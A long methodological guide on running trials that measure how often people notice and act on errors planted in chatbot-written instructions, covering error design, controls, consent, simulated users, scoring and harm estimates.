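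More extreme wording would make the error easier to see but would spoil the match. Parcel tape would let the wheel come off almost at once, which is a different and worse danger than an overstretched stud. A torque of 1,000 foot-pounds is beyond the range of an ordinary wheel wrench, so readers couldn't carry out the step even if they believed it.

The version meant to be obvious still has to go through the pilot. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein had people search texts for contradictions between neighbouring sentences, and some who missed them still rated their understanding as high. If most pilot readers miss the contradiction between 100 and 136, the version isn't obvious.

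This set is good for comparing how often people notice the error, but less good for comparing what they do next. The obvious version contains the right torque, so a reader who notices the problem can probably fix it on the spot, while someone who doubts the subtle version has to look the value up.

To check that the errors are equally severe, the evaluator can ask a mechanic to rate the finished job ("wheel nuts at 136 newton-metres on this car") without seeing the instructions. A mechanic who reads the instructions may rate the obvious version as worse because it looks more careless. The pilot readers should judge only the text. One matched set can't represent every kind of procedure, so a trial needs several sets from different jobs.

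### When the subtle errors are also the harmless ones

Evaluators can easily end up with obvious errors that are dangerous and subtle ones that are trivial. Dangerous errors that come to mind quickly tend to be glaring, and a small change to a number is often harmless. Suppose a trial gets these invented results:

| Planted errors | Readers who carry out the step | Damage each time | Average damage per reader |
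|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious and serious | 10% | $500 | $50 |
| Subtle and trivial | 80% | $5 | $4 |

The trial doesn't show that subtle errors do less than a tenth of the harm of obvious ones, or that readers are careful when it matters, because it included no subtle errors that cost $500. If readers would also carry out 80% of those, the average damage would be $400 per reader, eight times the figure for obvious errors.

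It also can't explain the 10%. Readers may have rejected those steps because the errors were easy to see or because the steps looked dangerous. Subtlety and severity can also increase together. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues' contractors planted were both harder to spot and more severe on average than the natural ones, so a simple comparison of the two sets can't separate the effects of subtlety and severity.

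The remedy is to plant errors of all four kinds: obvious and serious, obvious and trivial, subtle and serious, and subtle and trivial. The four won't be equally common in real chatbot output, and most subtle errors may well be trivial. Their frequencies affect how much weight each kind gets in an estimate of total harm, but the evaluator still needs to measure how people respond to errors that are both subtle and serious, even if they are rare.

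## Running the trial safely and fairly

Once the errors are ready, the evaluator must decide who will follow the instructions, what to compare the results with, how often the instructions will be wrong and how to keep everyone safe. Published trials give guidance on comparison groups and simulated users. They give much less on how to study dangerous steps, so the advice on that is based mostly on reasoning.

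### Choosing the participants

Beginners are usually the right people to study, since they are the main audience for this kind of advice. But they often fail for reasons unrelated to the planted error, as in the biology and PowerPoint studies. Hobbyists finish more jobs, which makes the effect of one wrong step easier to see, but they recognise some errors that would fool a beginner. Professionals are mainly useful for setting an upper limit on how many errors people catch, since beginners will probably also miss the errors that mechanics miss. A reasonable compromise is to recruit beginners who have passed a short practical test, such as removing and refitting a wheel with correct instructions.

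Cost often determines who takes part in a trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance. The trials had a median of 110 participants. One researcher had recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Another pointed out that complete newcomers to generative AI may get little from it until they have practised. An evaluator should therefore measure people's experience with both the job and chatbots beforehand, and spread each level of experience evenly across the groups.

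Participants also need a reason to finish the job, because someone paid by the hour loses nothing if a repair fails, unlike someone whose own tap is leaking. To give them one without putting their homes at risk, evaluators can let them keep what they make, such as a lamp that an electrician has checked, and pay a bonus if the job works. The bonus should be close to what a real failure would cost, because a larger one could make people unusually careful. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who got rewards and feedback followed fewer wrong answers.

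### Which comparison shows that AI made the difference

Suppose participants tighten wheel nuts on a test rig, following steps that give either the right torque or the wrong one. The steps are labelled as coming from either a chatbot or a manufacturer. Another group uses ordinary web search instead of the steps. The results in the table are invented.

| Source | Overtighten with faulty steps | Overtighten with correct steps |
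|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a chatbot's answer | 70% | 10% |
| Labelled as the manufacturer's manual | 80% | 10% |
| Own web search | 25% (no steps supplied) | 25% (no steps supplied) |

Under the chatbot label, faulty steps raise overtightening by 60 percentage points compared with correct steps. This shows that the error causes harm, but not that the harm is specific to AI, because the same error causes even more harm under the manual's label. Comparing the labels shows whether people trust a chatbot more or less than a manual. An evaluator needs to test correct steps under both labels too, since a manual's label might make people follow all instructions more closely, not just faulty ones.

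Only a comparison with the search group can show whether people would be better off without the chatbot, and the result depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If one procedure in 20 contains this error, 13% of the chatbot's users overtighten the nuts (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 70%), about half the rate in the search group. The chatbot causes more overtightening than search only if more than a quarter of its procedures contain the error. A trial that compared only faulty chatbot steps with search would make almost any chatbot look harmful.

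The text has to suit its label. Few manuals have a chatbot's chatty tone, so some readers may not believe that a chatbot's text came from a manual. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) deals with this by varying style and label separately. The researchers wrote financial advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community, then showed it with the right label, a wrong one or none.

The evidence on labels is mixed. According to *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated AI advice about half a standard deviation higher when it had an "Expert" label than when it had none, but labels made little difference to advice in an expert's style. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), labels had little effect on most of the ratings 100 people gave medical answers. Labels did change trust ratings for the doctors' answers and accurate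 AI answers, but had no clear effect on those for inaccurate AI answers. A label's effect on correct text may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on text with errors. These results are all ratings, so they don't show whether labels change what people do.

#### Keeping AI out of the search group

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI, so a group that only searches the web may still get AI answers. The evaluator should leave those answers in if the question is whether chatbots are worse than what people would otherwise use today. If the question is whether AI of any kind makes a difference, the evaluator has to block them, perhaps by supplying a fixed collection of web pages.

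Participants may also secretly use a chatbot. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested locked-down laptops and an "amnesty" after the session, in which people can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. They also recommended rewarding participants for following the rules, because a bonus for success gives the search group a reason to cheat.

Some of those researchers would exclude anyone who cheated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis and adding a separate estimate that adjusts for cheating. This is safer because the people who cheat are probably often the ones who were stuck, so removing them would make the search group look more capable than it was.

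### How often the instructions should be wrong

A trial costs less when more of its procedures contain errors. Suppose an evaluator wants to observe 200 attempts at a faulty procedure, and each participant completes four procedures in a session that costs $50.

| | One procedure in two is faulty | One in 20 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures needed | 400 | 4,000 |
| Participants needed | 100 | 1,000 |
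| Cost | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Participants needed if only each person's first faulty procedure counts | about 213 | about 1,080 |

The last row matters because a person who notices one error will probably look harder for the next. When errors are frequent, most participants meet several, and their later attempts show how people behave once they are suspicious. Counting only each participant's first encounter with an error solves this, and narrows the difference in cost from tenfold to fivefold.

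The expensive trial, in which errors are rare, gains less than it seems to, because nobody can tell from four procedures whether errors occur in one in 20 or not at all. A participant whose third procedure is the first faulty one has seen two sound ones in either trial, and has no more reason to trust the instructions in one than in the other. Rare errors are worth the money only if each person completes many procedures, perhaps 20 over several weeks, so that trust has time to build. The farmer in Chuzhou used his app for more than a year before it ruined his crop.

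A cheaper design gives everyone three short, sound procedures and then a fourth that is faulty for half of them. With 400 participants, this produces 200 attempts at a faulty procedure and 200 at a correct one for comparison. Everyone starts the fourth procedure with the same experience of the first three, and nobody sees more than one planted error. The evaluator should vary which procedure comes last, in case participants talk to each other. Because people miss more errors when errors are rare, this design will probably still underestimate how many they miss in everyday use.

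*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing errors put people off using an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

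This is a small drop. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it just had, its value to them would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25, instead of by 6. The gap may be partly because success also depended on the participants' own requests. The researchers had shown the errors openly, and subtle errors should cause even less suspicion because people are less likely to notice them. Feedback could still alert participants to the errors, so an evaluator should withhold their individual results until the end, as Anthis and colleagues did.

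### Choosing a setting

The setting determines which of the five questions between the text and the harm a trial can answer.

| Setting | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a screen | Whether readers notice the error | Nobody has to act |
| Simulator | Which actions people take, including dangerous ones | Mistakes have only the effects its designers included |
| Disposable computer | Real installation and configuration, and recovery | People may be careless with a machine that isn't theirs |
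| Rig with sacrificial parts | Real use of tools, and functional checks | Expensive, and suits only some jobs |

A disposable computer is probably the best choice for testing software instructions. The evaluator can restore it in minutes, and participants can do real damage to it without hurting anyone. To make participants care about the computer, the evaluator could have them first create a file on it that they will need later to earn their bonus.

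For wheel nuts, participants could work on a hub bolted to a workbench, with fresh studs for each person and a wrench that records the torque, so the worst outcome would be a ruined stud. Using real equipment also reveals problems that people would never encounter by only reading instructions on a screen. In a pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment, and the volunteers became very confused when they tried to use the equipment.

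#### Stopping before a dangerous act

Some steps are too dangerous even for a rig, such as mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner. The evaluator can then stop participants just before the act and count their commitment to it as the outcome. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Choose the last action before harm becomes possible, such as tilting the second bottle over the bucket.
2. Replace the dangerous materials with harmless ones, so that nobody gets hurt if the experimenter reacts too slowly.
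3. Interrupt at that point in every group, and at a few harmless steps as well. Otherwise the interruption itself tells people that something is wrong.
4. Count only people who began the action, not those who said they would.

Counting commitments overstates harm a little, because some people would have stopped partway, for instance when a nut began to feel too tight. The evaluator can estimate how many from a similar job that is safe to finish. In an invented example, if 75% of participants commit to the dangerous act, and 27 of 30 people who reach the same point in the safe job go on to finish it, a reasonable estimate is that 67.5% would have completed the dangerous act (75% × 90%). However, people may stop less often when the job is safe. Stopping participants at commitment also prevents the evaluator from seeing whether they would have caught the mistake afterwards, so a trial that measures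 recovery needs the rig or the disposable computer.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

Planting an error deceives participants, at least by omission. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for ethics board approval and a debriefing whenever researchers use deception. It also says participants should know that AI is involved and that researchers are logging participants' actions.

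Telling participants about the error beforehand would make them look for it, but the evaluator doesn't have to claim that the instructions are correct. The consent form can state that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end, and the screen can show the same small-print notice as real chatbots, that AI can make mistakes. Participants should also know that they can stop at any time without losing their basic pay. This matters more than usual here because stopping may be the right response to a bad instruction.

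If a trial falsely labels instructions as a manufacturer's, using an invented brand avoids blaming a real company for the error. Participants also can't use a wrong torque value on their own cars. But nobody can know the right value for an invented product without a manual, so the evaluator has to supply a correct one for anyone who thinks of checking.

Telling participants that a step was wrong may not undo what they learned from it. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a test and then told them the scores were fake. The scores still influenced how people rated their own ability. Explaining that false impressions tend to persist worked much better than only saying the scores were fake.

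A debriefing should therefore include that explanation, and participants should repeat the step correctly before they leave. They can also take home a card with the right instruction. A short call a week later would show whether the correction had lasted. Postponing the debriefing until every session is over would stop participants from warning later ones, but would be hard to justify if someone could use the wrong instruction at home in the meantime. Participants may feel foolish, so it also helps to tell them that the researchers chose the error because most people miss it.

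### How a trial differs from real use

People in an experiment tend to assume that the researchers won't let anything bad happen. In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked people to do things such as pick up a venomous snake and take a coin out of acid. People pretending to be hypnotised complied about as readily as those who were hypnotised, and participants said afterwards that they had assumed they would be safe. Someone who overtightens a nut on a chatbot's instructions in a laboratory may likewise be trusting the researchers more than the chatbot.

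Participants' trust in the researchers inflates the absolute rate at which they follow wrong steps. It distorts comparisons between groups less, because participants in every group share that trust. Evaluators can reduce the problem by having participants ask for the steps themselves, in an ordinary chat window and preferably at home. Evaluators can also ask afterwards, "Did you think we had checked these instructions?" and see whether those who answered yes followed more wrong steps.

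Time limits may discourage checking. Liu and colleagues set the difficulty of their tasks so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish within 15 minutes. That suits a study of how people use a chatbot, but it leaves little time to look things up. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite lack of time as a reason skilled professionals accept wrong output. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a time limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers, but they had little to look up. A trial of repair instructions should have a generous time limit and pay participants for finishing the job rather than for speed. If people would be in a hurry in the real situation, as a driver at the roadside would be, the evaluator can test time pressure as a separate condition.

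Relying on a fixed script is the hardest of these problems to solve. A script gives everyone the same error, but real users ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot's reply may correct the error or defend it. Letting a live model answer is more realistic but harder to control. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model began refusing more requests during the planning of a study, apparently after an update.

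A workable compromise is to use a fixed first answer, let a locked version of a model reply to follow-up questions, and record how often it withdraws the error. The evaluator should count those corrections as part of the chatbot's behaviour and keep the participants who received them in the analysis. Instructing the chatbot to defend the error, as Liu and colleagues did, shows what happens in the worst case.

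Participants will know whether they are using a chatbot, and some will behave as they think AI users should. But the person who inspects the finished work, such as a mechanic measuring the studs, can be blind to which instructions the participant had, so they can't favour one group.

### Can simulated users replace people?

The evidence is mostly against relying on language models to stand in for users in this kind of trial, although they cost almost nothing and can't get hurt. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared models with 50 people in an earlier study who had seen the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

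Of the four models in the main test, Mistral Small came closest to the human rates, but it was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across 15 conditions. That is only slightly better than predicting the overall human average for every condition, which would have been off by 27.2 points. When the AI sounded certain about a law question, 83% of people relied on it, compared with 33% for Mistral Small and 2% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. An evaluator who used these models would have greatly underestimated how persuasive confident answers are.

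The models did rank the conditions in roughly the right order, mainly because, like people, they relied more on confident answers than on hesitant ones. Giving the simulated users different personalities reduced one small model's average error from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but made it worse at predicting differences between subjects. Wang and Hu tested only open models and compared them with only one small human study, so the best current models may do better.

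Larger studies of other tasks also found problems with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, which made AI systems look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the AI look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately hard ones, so a single correction couldn't fix the results. In an Oxford study of medical decisions with about 1,300 participants, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures of real ones.

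*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports the best result in favour of simulating users, in maths tutoring and document writing. Simulators that had profiles of real users rated AI assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would be perfect agreement on the order). This is good enough to help choose between assistants, but it is little help in estimating how many people would follow a wrong step, because two sets of ratings can have the same order and very different levels.

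Planted errors make it harder still to use a model in place of a human participant. The model may supply the right torque when a beginner couldn't, or repeat the false belief that produced the error. It also can't feel a nut tighten or get tired of looking for the manual.

Simulated users are still useful before the trial. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using them in pilots to find confusing steps and loopholes cheaply. They could also generate follow-up questions for testing how the chatbot responds when someone doubts the planted error. The evaluator should then check those questions against a few real users, who are likely to be less patient and less clear about what they want.

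## Scoring the results and estimating harm

For each planted error, a trial should establish whether the participant noticed it and whether they carried out the step, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them for the instructions that give a wheel torque of 100 foot-pounds when the car needs 100 newton-metres.

| | Carried out the wrong step | Didn't carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice | Unnoticed and done: sets the wrench to 100 foot-pounds | Unnoticed but not done: has no torque wrench and stops when the nut feels firm |
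| Noticed | Noticed and done anyway: thinks the figure looks high but uses it | Noticed and corrected: looks up the figure and uses 100 newton-metres |

If the error is a missing step, following the instructions means skipping that step, for example by fitting a gas hose without testing it for leaks.

Researchers who study phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money) already separate judgement from action. Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, had people decide whether emails were phishing and, as a separate task, what to do with them. People acted cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were poor at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, recorded how malicious each of 40 emails seemed to people and whether they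 would keep it, delete it or look for more information. A trial of instructions should also record looking for more information separately, since someone who looks up a torque value hasn't corrected anything yet.

People who notice an error may replace it with another one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected an AI's wrong suggestion got only 28.9% of those questions right. For example, a driver who doubts a torque of 100 foot-pounds and guesses 60 newton-metres will leave the wheel nuts too loose instead of too tight. The evaluator should count these new errors separately from corrections.

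Some people would have made the planted mistake without any instructions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we can't infer reliance when a person's own first answer matches the AI's. Drivers often have no first answer, but researchers can use a control group instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who got advice with people who didn't, and divides the actual change by the largest change possible. In the earlier invented example, 25% of people using web search overtightened the nuts, compared with 70% of those with faulty chatbot steps. That is an increase of 45 percentage points out of a possible 75, so the error misled 60% of the people who would otherwise have got it right, assuming the faulty steps didn't prevent anyone from overtightening.

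### Recording what people notice without prompting them

The evaluator can't ask participants whether anything looks wrong while they work, and so must rely on what they do unprompted and on questions asked afterward.

The best evidence of doubt in a log is an action that a person would be unlikely to take without it, such as asking the chatbot whether it meant newton-metres. A pause is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues logged any three seconds without input as idleness, but a person may be idle because they are doubtful, reading or bored. The long pauses in the ranking task looked like doubt because the messages people typed next questioned the chatbot's answer.

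Having participants think aloud worked badly in Liu and colleagues' pilots. Unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervised ones found the task more demanding. When the researchers instead asked people to label their actions afterwards, many restated what they had done without explaining why. Think-aloud is probably best kept for a small separate group, whose comments can help the evaluator interpret the other participants' logs.

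*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to question people afterwards. In its test of how well people work with AI, once they finish, their work is locked and the AI is switched off. They then answer questions about what their own work says or does. An answer counts as right if it describes the work accurately, even when the work is wrong. This separates people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they did.

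As in the pilot, the questions should go from open to specific. For the wheel nuts, they could be:

1. What torque did you use, and how did you choose it?
2. Was there anything you would have liked to check?
3. One of the steps may have been wrong. Which one, if any?

A driver who answers the first question with "100 newton-metres, like my last car" may never have noticed that the instructions said foot-pounds. If so, the error went unnoticed, but the driver didn't act on it. Doubts first mentioned in answer to the third question shouldn't count as noticing, because people who have just learned that a step may have been wrong may sincerely misremember having doubted it.

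The evaluator should write the scoring rule before seeing any results. A reasonable rule is to count an error as noticed if the log shows the participant checking the step containing it, or if they raise it in answer to the first two questions. Scorers shouldn't know which version of the instructions each participant had. Some cases will still be unclear, so the evaluator should report the detection rate with and without them.

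### From outcomes to an estimate of harm

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot writes 1,000 procedures, of which 80 contain one subtle error and 20 contain one obvious error.

Readers miss 56 of the 80 subtle errors and carry out 90% of the ones they miss. They notice the other 24 but still carry out 25% of them. They notice 95% of the obvious errors and carry out 2% of those, along with 90% of the obvious errors they miss. Later checks fail to catch 40% of the resulting faults.

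| | Subtle errors | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures with an error | 80 | 20 |
| Unnoticed and done | 50.4 | 0.9 |
| Noticed and done anyway | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Noticed and corrected | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Unnoticed but not done | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Faults made | 56.4 | 1.3 |
| Faults that escape later checks | about 23 | about 0.5 |

Subtle errors are four times as common as obvious ones here, but they leave about 44 times as many faults. The two kinds would cause equal harm only if each fault from an obvious error did about 44 times as much damage as one from a subtle error.

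The 40% is the easiest number to get wrong. It has to be the share of faults that escape among people who carried out the wrong step, because the errors people act on most may also be the hardest to catch later. Suppose the 80 subtle errors are of two kinds, 40 of each. People carry out 90% of the first kind, which includes wrong torque values, and 70% of those faults escape. They carry out 51% of the second kind, and 10% of those escape. Averaging the two escape rates gives 40% and an estimate of 23 remaining faults, but the true number is about 27 (40 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.51 × 0.1).

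#### Weighting by severity

The next step is to estimate what the remaining faults cost. This table does so for the subtle errors, again with invented figures.

| Result | Share of faults | Number per 1,000 procedures | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted time | 80% | 18.0 | $10 | $180 |
| Damaged property | 18% | 4.1 | $300 | $1,220 |
| Injury | 2% | 0.45 | $20,000 | $9,020 |

The total is about $10,400, or roughly $10 per procedure. Injuries account for 87% of it, although fewer than one procedure in 2,000 causes one. If 0.5% of the faults caused an injury instead of 2%, the total would be less than $4,000. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the share of faults that cause an injury, which is the number a trial is least able to measure.

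A single total also hides this uncertainty. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, used simulation to estimate the cost of phishing. An evaluator can do the same for instructions by drawing each input at random from its plausible range, repeating the calculation thousands of times and reporting the spread of results. Canfield and Fischhoff also found that the most vulnerable users accounted for a large share of the risk. If this is also true of repairs, an average over all readers would understate the danger to beginners.

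Some people object to putting a price on injuries. Peh and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their test by capping a task's score after a serious failure, however good the rest of the work is. An evaluator can follow the same principle by reporting the expected number of injuries next to the total cost, so that saving many people ten minutes doesn't offset a few burns.

### Why a detection rate misleads

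Detection rates are easy to measure, but people can notice more errors without doing less damage. Suppose readers are given 80 steps with subtle errors, and a warning raises the share of errors they notice from 30% to 50%. Many of the new doubts are weak, so readers now carry out half of the steps they doubt instead of a quarter. If they also carry out 90% of the steps whose errors they miss, they make 56 faults (40 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5), almost as many as the 56.4 expected without the warning (56 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.25).

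An intervention can appear to work on one measure and not on another. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. Afterwards, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would fail. An earlier study had used the same questions and lessons but found no improvement in how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Both results could be correct, because a person may know not to trust the AI on a question and still be unable to answer it. The newer study was small, and it tested people on the same questions before and after the lessons, so practice may explain some of the gain.

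#### Suspicion and discernment

A detection rate also rises if people simply doubt everything. The standard way to separate suspicion from discernment is signal detection theory, which compares how often people flag wrong steps with how often they flag right ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems, and Peh and colleagues use it to score how well people check AI-written drafts. The first measure is sensitivity, written *d′*:

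*d′* = *z*(share of wrong steps flagged) − *z*(share of right steps flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A *d′* of 0 means people flag right and wrong steps equally often and so can't tell them apart.

The second measure is the criterion, which is the negative of the average of the same two *z* values. A high criterion means people need strong evidence before they flag a step.

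| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 30% | 60% |
| Right steps flagged | 10% | 34% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Criterion | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Group B catches twice as many errors because it is more suspicious of steps in general, not because it is better at telling wrong steps from right ones. Its slightly lower *d′* isn't evidence that it is worse at this, either. If each group saw 160 wrong steps and 160 right ones, the margin of error on the difference in *d′* would be about 0.44, much larger than the difference itself.

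Overall accuracy can't replace these measures, because which group scores higher can depend on how many steps are wrong. If half of the steps are wrong, group A judges 60% of all steps correctly and group B 63%. If only 2% are wrong and neither group's behaviour changes, group A scores 89% and group B 66%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly warns that equal performance can hide different patterns of error.

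*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people adopted 77% of an AI's right suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones on a set of low-confidence questions. Counting each rejection as a flag gives a *d′* of about 0.46, lower than either invented group's.

Evaluations of the online game *Bad News* show how easy it is to mistake suspicion for discernment. Players spread fake news to learn the tricks, and in the first evaluation they rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that when two of them reanalysed the available data, the game had made people more sceptical of all headlines in most of the experiments but had improved discernment in only two. In one of those two, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so discernment may have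 seemed to improve only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that experiment with 150 people, swapped the sets for half of them, and found no significant change in discernment or scepticism. Some other recent experiments have found small gains in discernment, so the game may help a little.

An evaluator who tests people before and after a lesson should swap the planted errors in the same way. The correct steps should be chosen as carefully as the errors. Peh and colleagues recommend including true statements that look surprising, because people can leave bland ones unflagged without any discernment. Loosening the wheel nuts before jacking up the car would work well, since it is correct but may look like a mistake to a beginner.

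If participants flag all the errors or none of them, *d′* becomes infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number flagged and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

#### When extra suspicion is worth it

More suspicion can still reduce harm. In 1,000 steps of which 20 are wrong, group B catches 12 errors and group A catches 6, but group B also questions about 235 more correct steps than group A. Suppose each needless check costs $1 of someone's time. If acting on an error costs $200, group B's extra catches save $1,200 for about $235 of extra checking. If acting on an error costs $20, they save only $120, less than the extra checking costs.

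Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best criterion. If correct decisions carry no cost or benefit of their own, it reduces to a simple rule. A person should check a step when:

odds that the step is wrong > cost of a needless check ÷ cost of acting on an error

If checking a step costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $200, a step is worth checking when the chance that it is wrong is above 0.5%. When 2% of steps are wrong, the average step is well above that threshold, so people should check nearly every step. If an uncaught error costs $20, the threshold rises to 5%, so they should check only the steps that look more doubtful than average.

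In Canfield and Fischhoff's simulation of phishing, making people more cautious brought a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. But checking a repair instruction may take longer than deleting an email, and a person who doubts too many correct steps may give up on the repair or start ignoring their own doubts.

### How many participants a trial needs

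Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new layout raises detection from 30% to 45%. A common formula for the number of observations in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the layout makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 0.30 and 0.45, the answer is about 160 observations per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% versus 35%, takes nearly 1,400 per group.

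An observation is one person's response to one planted error. If each person sees four errors, 40 people per group would provide 160 observations, but that isn't enough, because a careful person will tend to notice several of them. Vets have the same problem with animals from one herd, which tend to be alike. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

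design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *b* is the number of observations per person, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between one person's answers. With four errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. Each group then needs 256 observations (160 × 1.6), or 64 people.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, but it covers groups of people, such as seminar classes. One person's answers may well be more alike than those of different people in a class. At a correlation of 0.5, the trial would need 100 people per group. A pilot can provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

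Showing each person four errors is still cheaper than recruiting 160 people per group to see one each, if the evaluator can accept that participants may become more suspicious. Peh and colleagues note that a person's score on a practical test depends heavily on which tasks they get, so it is better to spread the observations over ten different errors than to collect them all on one incorrect wheel torque.

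#### What zero injuries means

Serious injuries will probably be too rare to appear in a trial. If none occur in *n* attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no injuries would be about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use this "rule of 3" for side effects that don't occur in their trials.

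If 200 people follow faulty instructions and none gets hurt, the injury rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 injuries over a million such attempts. After *n* attempts without an injury, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 attempts without an injury. The true rate may be far below the upper limit, or even zero.

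The rule also works only if someone would have noticed an injury. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed people. A trial that ends when the wheel is back on will record no broken studs, even if half the studs break within two years.

Measuring an earlier and more common result avoids some of this problem. The evaluator can count how many studs stretched permanently, which might be 30 in 200, and then ask engineers how often a stretched stud breaks on the road. Their estimate may be very uncertain, but at least the uncertainty is visible.

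### Do better models solve the problem?

Suppose a new model halves the share of procedures with an error, from 8% to 4%, but people now act on 80% of the errors instead of 50%, because they trust the model more and the remaining errors are harder to see. The number of wrong steps they carry out per 1,000 procedures then falls from 40 to 32, so the harm falls by only a fifth.

There are reasons to expect people to become somewhat less vigilant. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable models' errors are harder to detect because their output is more convincing. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether images of blood cells showed cancer. When 10% of the images showed cancer, students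 missed an average of 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion beforehand. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote helps only when each voter is right more than half the time. For the same reason, asking a few equally inexperienced friends might not help someone catch a subtle error.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a more capable AI sometimes makes the person and the AI less accurate as a team, depending on how the person combines the AI's evidence with their own. If the person combined the evidence ideally, the team would always be at least as accurate as the person or the AI alone.

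But weaker vigilance can cancel only part of the gain, because people probably miss most subtle errors already. In the harm estimate above, readers carried out about 70% of the subtle errors. If a new model halved those errors from 80 to 40 and readers carried out every one, they would make 40 faults, down from 56.

Wolfe's luggage experiment supports the same conclusion. Volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when one picture in a hundred contained one than when one in ten did, but the number of missed tools per 1,000 pictures fell from 16 to 3. If people check instructions the way the volunteers checked luggage pictures, making errors rarer prevents far more missed errors than the loss of vigilance adds.

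The total harm from a better model would rise only if something else got worse. People might stop testing the finished work. If the share of faults that escape later checks rises from 40% to 60% in the first example, the number that remain rises from 16 to about 19 per 1,000 procedures, even though the model makes half as many errors. People might also use the chatbot more. A 25% increase in the number of procedures they follow would cancel the original one-fifth reduction, though some of those people would otherwise have followed worse advice or guessed.

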